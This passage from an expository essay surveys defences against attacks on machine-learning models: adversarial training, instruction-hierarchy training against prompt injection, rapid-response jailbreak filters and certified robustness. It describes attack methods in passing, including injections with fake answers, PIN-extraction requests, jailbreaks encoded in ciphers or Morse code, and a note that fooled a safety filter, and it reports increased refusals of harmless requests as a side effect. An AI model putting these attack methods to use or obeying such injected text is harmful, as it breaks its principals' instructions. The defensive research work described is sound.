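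Here δ is the attacker's change, so the inner maximum is the loss after the most harmful change within the budget. The outer minimum means choosing parameters θ that keep the average of this worst-case loss low. If the worst-case loss on an input is close to zero, no change within the budget can fool the model on that input, whatever method the attacker uses.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, which works as follows:

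1. Pick a random starting point within the budget around the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at that point, and move every number in the input by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
3. If a number is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection, written Π.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

One update is therefore x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇_x L)). Take the input (0.60, 0.30), with ε = 0.10 and α = 0.04. The first number can range from 0.50 to 0.70 and the second from 0.20 to 0.40. Suppose the random start is (0.68, 0.27) and the gradient there is (1.5, −0.2). Only the signs count, so the first number rises by 0.04 and the second falls by 0.04, which gives (0.72, 0.23). The projection moves 0.72 back to its upper limit, so the update ends at (0.70, 0.23). The next update uses the gradient at this point.

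The training algorithm then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered input, with the original label as the correct answer. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues allowed each colour value to change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 and ran seven updates to the input of 2 each, enough to move a value almost from one end of its permitted range to the other. Each update needs its own gradient, so this training takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

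How well the method works depends on how close the search comes to the true maximum loss. To check this, Mądry and colleagues took a few test images and started the search from 100,000 random points around each. The final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a network that resists this search will resist any attack that relies only on gradients.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports a digit classifier that kept 89.3% accuracy at ε = 0.3 under the strongest attack tested. A network of the same design with ordinary training fell to 6.4% under a single-step attack. On CIFAR-10 the best figure was 45.8%, which the paper calls "still far from satisfactory". It expects larger networks to do better, because a boundary that stays a set distance from every example must be more complicated than one that only separates the classes. The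 smallest networks trained against the multi-step attack gave the same answer for every image.

### Why a list of known attacks is not enough

A developer could patch a model by collecting attacks that fool it and adding them to the training data once. The model can learn to handle those attacks while its decision boundary stays close to ordinary inputs everywhere else. Retraining also moves the boundary, so the most harmful input changes afterwards may not be among those collected. Adversarial training instead attacks every example again on each pass through the data, using the model's current parameters.

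The search also has to be thorough. Mądry and colleagues trained some networks on fresh attacks from the single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues. When the method could alter each image by a large amount, the networks overfitted to the narrow range of changes it produces. They did poorly on unaltered images and had no resistance to the multi-step search.

Even a thorough search covers only the threat model that the developer wrote down. The digit classifier's accuracy dropped sharply once the budget slightly exceeded the 0.3 used in training. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, object that adversarial training assumes a single worst-case attacker, although defenders are usually unsure what attackers will do. They average over a probability distribution of attacks instead of training against the worst one, and report that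 this can protect against kinds of attack that were absent from training. Averaging suits a defender who is uncertain about the attacker, but attackers who can study the finished model will choose the attack it handles worst, and training against the worst case is meant to cover them.

### The cost in accuracy

The large CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that such a loss may be unavoidable. They invented a simple kind of data for which they could prove it:

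- The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
- One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features is a random number with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

Let the number of weak features be d = 10,000 and let η = 0.03. The sign of one weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η = 0.06 can move that mean to −0.03y, which makes the sign wrong about 99.9% of the time.

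A better classifier cannot avoid the conflict. Among 10,000 examples, the strong feature points to the wrong label in about 500. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes at most 100 mistakes, so it must get at least 400 of those 500 right, which it can do only by relying on the weak features over the strong one. If an attacker reverses the weak features of the other 9,500 examples, they look like the 500, with strong and weak features in conflict. The classifier again relies on the weak ones and gets at least 80% of these examples wrong, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. In general, if the strong feature points to the right label with probability p, a classifier with accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p).

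Tsipras and colleagues also proved that adversarial training helps on these data. Ordinary training of a linear classifier gives over 99% accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training makes the classifier rely on the strong feature and gives 95% for both, so accuracy falls by about five points in exchange for robustness.

One reply is that real images differ from the invented data, in which a tiny change to each weak feature makes typical examples of the two classes hard to tell apart, except by the strong feature. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that images of different classes this close together are too rare to appear in the standard test sets. It concludes that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic" and looks for the cause in current training methods. The paper argues that an accurate and robust classifier exists but, like the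 theorem of Pal and colleagues on separated classes, does not show that anyone can train one.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues instead that the attack changes the right answer. After the attacker has reversed the weak features, the altered input may really be more likely to belong to the other class, so the classifier is correct to change its label. This resolves the problem if the right answer is the most likely class given the statistics of the data. But if people decide the right answer, and the weak features are textures they can't see, the classifier is wrong to change its label because they still see a dog.

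How much accuracy adversarial training loses also depends on the amount of data and the size of the model. When Tsipras and colleagues used few training images, adversarial training raised accuracy on unaltered images, most clearly for digits, and it lowered accuracy only when they used more. A network that is too small can gain robustness only by losing accuracy on ordinary images, as happened with the smallest networks of Mądry and colleagues.

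### The need for more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, noticed that much of the robustness a network gained from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to new images. Under attack, the network classified nearly all of its training images correctly, but only 47% of new ones.

They explain the gap with two classes of random inputs, each input made up of 10,000 numbers. In one class, the number at each position has an average of either +1 or −1, in a fixed pattern. In the other class, the signs are reversed. Every number also has noise with a standard deviation of 5. A classifier can use the numbers from a single training example as its weights. For a new input of the same class, the weighted sum averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

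Its weights are mostly noise, however, and their average size is about 4. An attacker who shifts each number by 0.5 against its weight lowers the sum by roughly 0.5 × 4 × 10,000 = 20,000, which reverses nearly every answer. If the learner averages 100 examples instead, the noise in the weights falls to 0.5 and their average size to about 1. The same attack then lowers the sum by only 5,000, which doesn't change the answer. Schmidt and colleagues proved that for data of this kind the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly as ε²√d, where d is the number of dimensions, although one example is enough for ordinary accuracy. No learning algorithm can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor.

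They also found that the requirement can disappear when every number in the data is exactly +1 or −1. A linear classifier still needs many more examples to be robust, but one that first rounds every number to +1 or −1 does not, because a change smaller than 1 never alters the rounded value. Handwritten digits are close to this case, since most of their pixels are nearly black or white. Adding a rounding step to an ordinary digit network made it almost as robust as the best published ones at ε = 0.1.

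No such shortcut exists for photographs, but the extra examples may not need labels. In the case with 10,000 noisy numbers, the classifier built from one labelled example is almost always right on unaltered inputs. It can therefore label 100 new inputs, which the learner can average to get robust weights. Researchers raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in much the same way, first with unlabelled photographs from the web and later with images from generative models. The method depends on how accurately the first classifier labels the new images, so it helps least with rare kinds of object.

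### Training language models to rank their instructions

A language model that resists prompt injection has to know whose instructions count. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to put the system prompt above the user's messages, and those above text from web pages and other tools. OpenAI has since added a level for application developers between the system and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule precisely. Let C₁, C₂ and so on be the sets of answers that each source would accept, from the highest rank to the lowest, and let B₀ be the set of all answers. Then

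B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i if any answer satisfies both, and B_i = B_(i−1) otherwise.

When a system prompt forbids revealing a PIN, the model should still answer in Spanish if the user asks it to, because it can follow both instructions. It should disregard a request for the PIN, because granting it would violate the system prompt.

Wallace and colleagues made training examples of both compatible and conflicting instructions. For the compatible ones, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different ranks. They then trained the model to write the poem it would have written if given the whole request at once. When instructions conflicted, they mostly trained the model to answer as if the lower-ranked instruction were absent. To produce effective injections for web pages, they trained a second model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it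 whenever its text misled the target model.

Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack that the researchers had deliberately left out of training, including jailbreaks. The gains on the omitted attacks suggest that the model had learned something more general than a list of known attacks. It also refused harmless requests more often when they looked like attacks, and the researchers expected powerful attacks to keep working. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking of instructions to five levels.

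In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) blame the weakness on the usual instruction training, which teaches a model to obey instructions wherever they appear. Their system takes the trusted prompt and the untrusted data separately, much as a parameterised query does. A small program joins them with reserved marker tokens and deletes any copies of the markers from the data. It repeats the deletion until none are left, because removing one copy can join the text around it into another.

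The model still has to learn what the markers mean. About half of the training examples are ordinary. In a quarter, the data end with an unrelated instruction, and in another quarter, the data contain a fake answer followed by a new instruction, as if the first task were finished. The correct output always answers the trusted prompt. After this training, handwritten attacks on two small open models succeeded at most 2% of the time, but a search that used the model's gradients to find a misleading string still succeeded more than half of the time.

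Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, trace this to a difference between classifiers and language models. Raising a classifier's probability for the right label lowers it for the few wrong ones. A language model can write so many different texts that training it towards the right answer barely affects the probability of the answer the attacker wants. SecAlign therefore trains on triples: an input with an injected question, a good answer to the trusted instruction, and a bad answer to the injection. For example, the trusted instruction asks for a program that tests whether a number is prime, and the data also ask whether dinosaurs exist. The loss is

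−log σ( β [ log π(good)/π₀(good) − log π(bad)/π₀(bad) ] )

where π is the probability the model gives an answer, π₀ the probability before this training, σ the logistic function, and β is set to 0.1. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training makes the bad answer e³⁰ times less likely and leaves the good one unchanged, the expression inside σ becomes 0.1 × 30 = 3 and the loss falls to 0.05.

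In the paper's tests, the strongest attacks succeeded against SecAlign 1% and 8% of the time on two models, compared with 27% and 45% against StruQ, and the quality of ordinary answers did not drop. SecAlign was trained only on simple injections prepared in advance, because the gradient search takes over half an hour per example. Its success against the search is evidence that training can generalise, although *May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes later attacks that broke such defences.

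### Loops that attack and retrain

Developers have since moved closer to the method of Mądry and colleagues. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind continuously runs automated attacks against its Gemini models and trains on the results. They found that this training can make a model harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities, but they do not expect it to be enough, because nobody can list every possible attack. OpenAI described a similar cycle of attacks and training for its Atlas browser in December 2025.

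*IH-Challenge*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, puts the search for attacks inside the training loop, using trial and error instead of gradient steps. Each task has a high-ranking instruction, such as never to reveal a certain PIN, and a short program that checks whether an answer obeys it. An attacking model writes a lower-ranked message, tries it on the current version of the target, and revises it based on the result, within a fixed number of tries. The target then trains on the final message.

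With this training, GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and paid human attackers succeeded less often. When Guo and colleagues left out a set of tasks that penalised needless refusals, the model's helpfulness score on safety tests fell from 0.77 to 0.61. Even with those tasks included, the share of comparisons that the model's answers won against an older model's fell from 71% to 66%.

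The tasks were simple enough for a program to grade, but the model also improved on subtle safety questions that no program could grade. This favours the view that training can teach a general rule. However, when the researchers trained a new attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate climbed steadily, so the search during training had missed attacks that a more persistent search could find. An image attack has to stay within ε of the original, whereas an injected message can be any text, which makes it much harder for a search to get close to the worst case. Guo and colleagues suggest training the attacker and target together.

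### The argument from human perception

People learn to recognise dogs and digits, and the small image changes that ruin an ordinary classifier's accuracy rarely fool them. Like the accounts clerk, they also seldom mistake what a letter says for something they decided themselves. If human brains can learn these things robustly, then robust learning is possible, and engineers may find a way to train a model to do it.

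The robustness of human vision counts against the claim that every possible classifier is fragile. It is weaker evidence against the claim that present designs are fragile, because a brain is not built like a present-day network. The comparison also favours people. Researchers choose perturbation budgets small enough that a person won't notice the change, so people pass the test almost by definition. Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system, so people have never faced the attacks that networks face. Tsipras and colleagues add that people are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. Human vision may therefore be an example of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

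Both sides accept that ordinary training produces fragile models, but they disagree about how much a developer can achieve by changing the training but not the architecture. If better training can remove most of the weakness, the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary classifiers should close as networks and datasets grow. On the structural view, some of the gap should remain, because fragile features help to predict the label. For language models, on the training view, each round of training should make it harder for attackers who know the defence to write a successful injection, until even a long search rarely finds one. On the structural view, a determined attacker will keep finding wordings that work for as long as instructions and data share one sequence.

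## The case for reacting quickly to attacks as they come

A defender can watch for attacks and respond to each one before it does much harm, rather than try to train a model that attackers can't fool. This approach accepts that attackers will keep finding ways in. Security experts often dismiss it as chasing one bug after another. Barth and colleagues proved that reacting can compete with planning ahead in a simple model of attackers and budgets.

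### A budget that follows the attacks

Barth and colleagues imagine a company's head of security who can't afford to fix every weakness in the company's systems. They model those systems as an attack graph. Each point is a state, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and each edge is a step from one state to another. An attack is a path from a fixed starting point. The attacker collects a reward at each point on the path, such as a large one for reaching a database of credit card numbers.

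The defender divides a budget B among the edges. If d(e) is the amount spent on edge e, an attack costs the attacker

cost = Σ d(e)/w(e), added up over the edges on the path

where w(e) is the edge's attack surface, which is larger for steps that are harder to defend. Barth and colleagues compare this to building a brick wall across a hallway: the wider the hallway, the more bricks it takes to reach a given height. Suppose the defender spends 0.6 on the edge to the web server, which has an attack surface of 2, and 0.4 on the edge from there to the database, which has an attack surface of 1. An attack on the database then costs 0.6/2 + 0.4/1 = 0.7. The attacker's profit is the total reward minus this cost. Spending makes an attack more expensive but never impossible.

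The game runs for many rounds. In each round, the defender divides the budget, and then the attacker, who knows the division, chooses a path. The defender sees the path only afterwards. The defender starts out knowing none of the edges or rewards, and discovers an edge only when an attacker uses it.

The reactive rule gives each edge that attackers have used a weight of

β^(−n/w)

where n is the number of past attacks that used the edge, w is its attack surface, and β is a number between 0 and 1. The defender divides the budget in proportion to the weights, so an edge that nobody has attacked gets nothing. If β = 0.8 and both attack surfaces are 1, an edge used in three attacks has a weight of 1.95 and an edge used in one attack has a weight of 1.25, so they get 61% and 39% of the budget. A β close to 0 would send almost everything to the edge with the most attacks, and a β close to 1 would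 hardly move the budget at all. The rule brings β closer to 1 as attacks accumulate, so the defender reacts less and less to any single one.

### How close reaction comes to the best plan

Barth and colleagues compare this rule with every fixed way of dividing the same budget, including the one that somebody who knew the whole graph and all the future attacks would choose. Over T attacks, the attacker's average profit per attack is higher against the reactive defender by at most

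B · √(ln|E| / 2T) + B · (ln|E| + m) / T

where |E| is the number of edges and m is the average of 1/w(e).

For example, a defender might have a budget of 1 to spread over 100 edges, each with an attack surface of 1, and face 1,000 attacks. Since ln 100 is about 4.6, the first term is √(4.6/2,000) = 0.048 and the second is 5.6/1,000 = 0.006. The attacker gains at most about 0.054 more per attack than against the best fixed allocation. This bound is 0.21 after 100 attacks and 0.016 after 10,000. After ten attacks it is slightly above 1, which guarantees nothing, because no attack on this graph can cost more than the whole budget.

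The gap shrinks because the attacker collects the same rewards against both defences, so they differ only in the costs they impose. An attacker can use an edge for free only the first time, before the reactive defender knows about it. After each further attack on that edge, the defender moves more of the budget to it. Some gap always remains. If an attacker tosses a coin in each round to choose between two edges, past attacks don't help to predict the next one, while an allocation chosen in hindsight can favour the edge that came up more often.

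### When the defender doesn't know what attackers want

A defender who plans ahead has to guess the attacker's aims, and a wrong guess can waste much of the budget. Suppose 100 edges lead from the starting point to 100 different places, only one of which holds anything the attacker wants. A planner who doesn't know which one divides a budget of 1 evenly among the edges, so each attack on the valuable place costs the attacker 0.01. Against a reactive defender, the first attack costs nothing. The defender then puts the whole budget on the edge that was attacked, the only one it knows of, and each later attack costs 1. Over 1,000 attacks, the attacker pays a total of 999 against the reactive defender and 10 against the planner.

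A planner can also misjudge how attackers weigh their costs. In an example from Barth and colleagues, the planner has a budget of 9 to protect two edges, which lead to rewards of 1 and 10. A planner who expects attackers to maximise profit spends the whole budget on the second edge, so attacking either edge yields a profit of 1. But an attacker who wants the highest return per unit of cost will always take the undefended edge. The reactive rule works against both kinds of attacker.

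Real attackers also overlook things. If a software company's own tests find five equally serious flaws, a planner should spend equally on all five. A reactive defender may notice that attackers are exploiting only one and repair it first.

### The conditions for relying on reaction

The defender must see the attacks, because the rule learns only from them. The defender must also be able to survive each attack, so that there is another round in which to use what it revealed. Finally, the defender must be able to move the budget without loss, as when a manager reassigns staff from firewall rules to database access. Barth and colleagues accept that planning ahead can be better where these conditions fail.

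Reacting quickly works better against some attacks on machine-learning models than others. A fraudster who needs a jailbreak hundreds of times to run a scam leaves a long trail of prompts, and each use does limited harm. But nobody can take back a stolen model or a patient's leaked diagnosis, so a defender who notices the breach can protect only the next victim. A driver could die the first time a car misreads an altered road sign, and a backdoor may leave the defender nothing to observe before the attack that matters.

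A further limit follows from Barth and colleagues' model, though they do not discuss it. They compare the reactive rule with the best fixed allocation, which uses the same budget on the same graph and can't remove an edge. If the graph has very many routes, even the best fixed allocation may leave all of them easy to attack, and a reactive rule that matches it then achieves little.

Suppose each of the 100 edges leads to something worth stealing, and the attacker uses them all equally often. The best fixed allocation then makes each attack cost 0.01. After 1,000 attacks, the reactive defender may fall short of this by as much as 0.054, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that attacks cost anything. The reactive rule would probably come close to 0.01 in practice, but that is too little to be much of a deterrent. With a million routes, the best fixed allocation would make each attack cost one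 millionth, and an attacker who took a new route every time would face no cost from the reactive defender. The theorem also doesn't compare reaction with structural defences, which change the graph itself, as parameterised queries do when they close off SQL injection.

A reactive defender can still cope with a million routes if they all pass through one edge. Suppose each attack uses a new wording to deceive an email assistant, but every attack then needs the assistant to send a file to an outside address. With β = 0.8, after 30 attacks each wording has a weight of 1.25, or 37.5 in total, while the edge for sending files has a weight of 1.25³⁰, or about 808. The defender therefore spends 96% of the budget on that edge, without having been told that it was the bottleneck. If the attacker only wants the model to write something harmful, there may be no later step to defend, so the defender's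 success depends heavily on how many different wordings it can block after seeing one.

### Learning from one example of each jailbreak

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested reacting quickly to jailbreaks. They note that attackers have publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release, and propose that developers put more effort into spotting new jailbreaks and blocking them quickly.

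They took six known jailbreak strategies and prepared two sets of attacks for each, one familiar and one unfamiliar. For example, one strategy writes a harmful request in code. The familiar attacks used a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, or the numbers that computers use for letters. The unfamiliar ones used Morse code. The targets were GPT-4o and two small open models, each behind a prompt filter called Llama Guard 2. The most successful of the five defences they compared works as follows:

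1. The defender observes one successful jailbreak of each strategy.
2. A language model summarises the strategy behind each jailbreak and writes similar prompts with other harmful goals, in 1,000 attempts per strategy. Peng and colleagues call this proliferation.
3. The defender retrains the filter on all these jailbreaks and an equal number of harmless prompts.
4. The defender adjusts the filter's threshold so that it blocks about as many harmless prompts as before.

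The attack success rate fell more than 240-fold on the familiar attacks and more than 15-fold on the unfamiliar ones. Most of this reduction came from the generated jailbreaks. Without them, attacks succeeded 12% of the time across both sets, compared with about 1.3% when the filter trained on all of them. In another of the five defences, a language model wrote text patterns that match known jailbreaks. These patterns cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold but were much less effective against unfamiliar ones.

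The researchers made the unfamiliar attacks by varying the same six strategies. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a defender retrains the filter may design attacks to exploit this, but they did not test such attackers. The filter is itself a language model, so it can be fooled too. The researchers initially got one of the strategies past it by adding a note to each message saying that the message was safe.

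Peng and colleagues set much the same conditions as Barth and colleagues. Developers have to find a jailbreak before criminals make much use of it and update the filter fast. Peng and colleagues consider rapid response alone inadequate if a single harmful answer could cause great damage.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a developer might test whether it responds to jailbreaks quickly enough. The developer patches every 24 hours. A criminal who finds a jailbreak can use only a few answers in that time, because they spend the rest of the day on other work, but a hired tester could submit many prepared requests. In the test, the developer therefore also patches whenever a tester has obtained as many answers as a criminal could use in a day. If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer creates variations of each one and gives them to other testers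 to see how well patching works.

### Filters that keep learning

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023 to study how well a filter catches jailbreaks over time. A filter trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They then retrained the filter every week on the new prompts, using the filter's own outputs as labels. With the threshold set to flag one harmless prompt in 1,000, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%. Having people label all the new prompts gave no better results.

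The method works because new jailbreaks in these data mostly resemble earlier ones, so the current filter can still label them correctly. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 texts, which the researchers combined with different harmful requests. They sampled the texts according to how many votes each had received on a website for sharing jailbreaks. Reusing so few texts and assuming that attackers do not try to evade the filter both make it easier to train the filter on its own labels.

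Piet and colleagues built a second detector for jailbreaks unlike any seen before. When a model gives a harmful answer, the detector separates the harmful request from the text around it and inserts ten other requests into that text, each for a different kind of harm. If the model complies with at least five, the surrounding text is probably a jailbreak that works for many purposes. Even with a looser limit on false alarms of one in 100, this detector missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, but it recognised some machine-generated attacks that the self-taught filter missed. The researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts.

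*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) automates the search for new attacks in another way. It retrains its filter when a detector finds prompts unlike its training data, which works only if new attacks look unusual. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on misinformation about territorial sovereignty, written in ordinary prose. The detector never triggered, so the filter never learned the new category. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, was 18.8 out of 100.

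Ming and colleagues describe a system that the security company Sangfor has used to update its commercial filter since April 2026. When Sangfor's staff confirm a new kind of attack, they give the system a description and at least 30 examples. Language models write about 4,000 training prompts, half of them harmless. The system keeps every prompt that the current filter gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, drops many of the others, and trains a new version of the filter. The update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand. From April to June the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on attacks in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

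The updates also helped against versions of the attacks from outside Sangfor. After learning from Sangfor customers' traffic, the filter scored between 92 and 97 on jailbreaks that the researchers reproduced from three published papers. However, each kind of threat needed its own update. On requests disguised in mathematical symbols, the filter's score rose from 58 to 69 after five updates for other threats, and reached 97 only after an update for that disguise.

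The figure of 16 to 24 hours excludes the time before anyone notices an attack, and the 15 threats are only those that somebody noticed. Some were discovered through customer complaints, as when a bank reported requests for help with gambling. Sangfor still requires a person to confirm each threat, partly because an attacker could otherwise poison the filter with misleading traffic.

### How AI companies react

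The largest AI companies combine filters with monitoring, outside reports and account bans. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its safety training may be months behind the latest jailbreaks, as Piet and colleagues point out. A separate filter is much quicker to update. Anthropic trains its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, on artificial examples generated from written rules about what the model may help with. In the company's tests, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

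A company can respond to an attack quickly, but its response can disrupt every user, as a case from June 2026 shows. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon got past its safeguards with prompts that made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

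According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), by the end of the month the company had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government had lifted the controls. Access resumed on 1 July. The new filter also flags harmless coding requests more often, and the 99% figure covers only the technique Amazon reported. Anthropic considers that technique minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

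Anthropic has set up a team to watch around the clock for reports of jailbreaks, and a programme on the platform HackerOne through which outside researchers can submit them. To decide which reports are most urgent, it has drafted a five-level severity scale. A jailbreak ranks higher if it gives attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere, works for many tasks, takes little skill to use, and is easy to find. Anthropic may raise the level if a jailbreak "exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch", so the company evidently expects some jailbreaks that it can't fix quickly.

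Some bug bounties begin before release, so they prepare for attacks rather than react to them. Anthropic has invited researchers to test filters it had not yet deployed by looking for universal jailbreaks, which work for many harmful requests. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, reports that by January 2026 testers had spent over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak. They did find narrower jailbreaks, and the UK AI Security Institute developed a more powerful attack method the next month.

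Companies can also remove the attacker. OpenAI (2025) reports that it disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, including scams and covert influence operations, and that it bans accounts that break its rules. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, compared with 690,000 in the same months of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Users appealed 398,000 times in the 2026 period, and the company reversed 42,000 bans.

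These figures cover all violations, most of which may have nothing to do with attacks on the model. The sixteenfold rise could reflect more users, more abuse or better detection. A count of bans also doesn't show how many offenders a company missed or how many returned under new names. Banned users can also switch to another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one company's models.

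### Why reaction suits hosted models

Most of these measures work only while the developer runs the model on its own servers. The developer can then monitor prompts, update the filter for all users at once, close accounts, and withdraw the model.

Once a developer has released a model's weights, anybody can run a copy on their own computer. The developer doesn't see what people ask those copies, so the first condition for successful reaction fails. The developer can publish a better filter or a retrained model, but an attacker can keep the old version and run it without a filter. Attackers can also search for jailbreaks in private for as long as they like. In Barth and colleagues' terms, the defender no longer sees the attacker's path and can't move the budget to the edges under attack.

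A business that runs a released model for its own customers can still monitor that service and update its filters. This can protect the customers from prompt injection, because the attacker has to reach them through the service. It does little against someone who wants a recipe for poison, because they can download their own copy of the model.

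## The case for models whose resistance can be proved

A developer can't patch copies of a model whose weights are already public, but anything the developer has proved about the model holds for every unmodified copy. Researchers in certified robustness try to prove, for a given input, that no change within a stated budget alters the model's answer. They doubt the alternative of testing a defence by attacking it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that one failed attack doesn't prove a defence secure, and that stronger attackers later broke many defences that had looked robust. A proof covers every attack within the budget, including those nobody has invented yet, so developers don't have to keep responding to new attacks of that kind.

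Adversarial training gives no such proof, because its search may miss the most harmful change. An exact check is impractical for large networks. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on provably stable networks, explains that exact checking is NP-complete for the most common kind of network, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

A linear model's resistance to small changes is easy to prove. The distance from an input to the decision boundary is the size of its score divided by the length of the list of weights. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The weights of the linear image model with 10,000 weights of 0.02 or −0.02 have length 0.02 × √10,000 = 2, so an image that scores −1 lies 0.5 from the boundary, and no change shorter than 0.5 can alter its label. The attack that flipped this image's label moved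 every pixel by 0.01, a change of length 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. Researchers want guarantees of this kind for models that are accurate enough to be useful.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues build a certifiable classifier out of any ordinary one, which they call the base classifier. Others had proposed the method earlier with weaker guarantees. It works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
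2. Have the base classifier label each noisy copy, and give the most common label as the answer.
3. Use the vote to calculate a radius within which no change to the input can alter that answer.

The radius is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 90% of a normal distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

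The proof works because the cloud of noisy copies moves with the input. If an attacker moves the input by much less than σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so most of the vote can't change. Cohen and colleagues showed that the winner would lose the most votes if the base classifier were linear, with a boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. In the example, this boundary is 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the input. A move of 0.3 towards it would cut the winner's share from 90% to 75%, and a move of 0.64 would cut it to 50%. Because this is the worst case for any classifier with the same vote, the proof needs no information about the network's internals and works for networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone.

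In practice, the defender has to estimate these probabilities from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winner and another 100,000 to estimate its share, which left at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. They needed so many because even a unanimous vote leaves some doubt about the true share. At this confidence level, a unanimous vote of 100 copies certifies a radius of 1.5σ, and a unanimous vote of 100,000 certifies 3.8σ.

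The base classifier must also recognise very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on them. A later approach cleans each copy with a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise, and then uses an ordinary classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the cleaned images can differ considerably from the originals because the diffusion model estimates the noise inaccurately. They retrained the classifier on noise chosen to make it fail, which raised certified accuracy on all three datasets they tried.

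### Networks with bounded sensitivity

Another approach limits the network's Lipschitz constant, so that a small change to the input can't change the output much. When layers follow one another, the constant of the whole network is at most the product of the layers' constants. In an ordinary network, this product is usually far too large to be useful. For example, if each of twenty layers can double a change, the bound is 2²⁰, or about a million.

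Designers therefore build networks from layers that never stretch a change, so that L is at most 1. Many of these layers use orthogonal matrices, tables of weights that rotate or reflect a list of numbers without altering its length. The network then certifies an input at a radius of

(highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2)

The √2 is there because a change to the input can lower the top score while raising the runner-up's. If the top two scores are 0.9 and 0.5 and L = 1, the radius is 0.4/1.41 = 0.28. Calculating it takes one run of the network and involves no randomness. In an illustration by Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network scored the right label for a CIFAR-10 photograph 10.2 above the runner-up, but a change of length 0.07 was enough to erase that lead. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 for the same photograph. Training also has to push the scores apart,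 since a network with a small L and tiny leads has certified radii close to zero.

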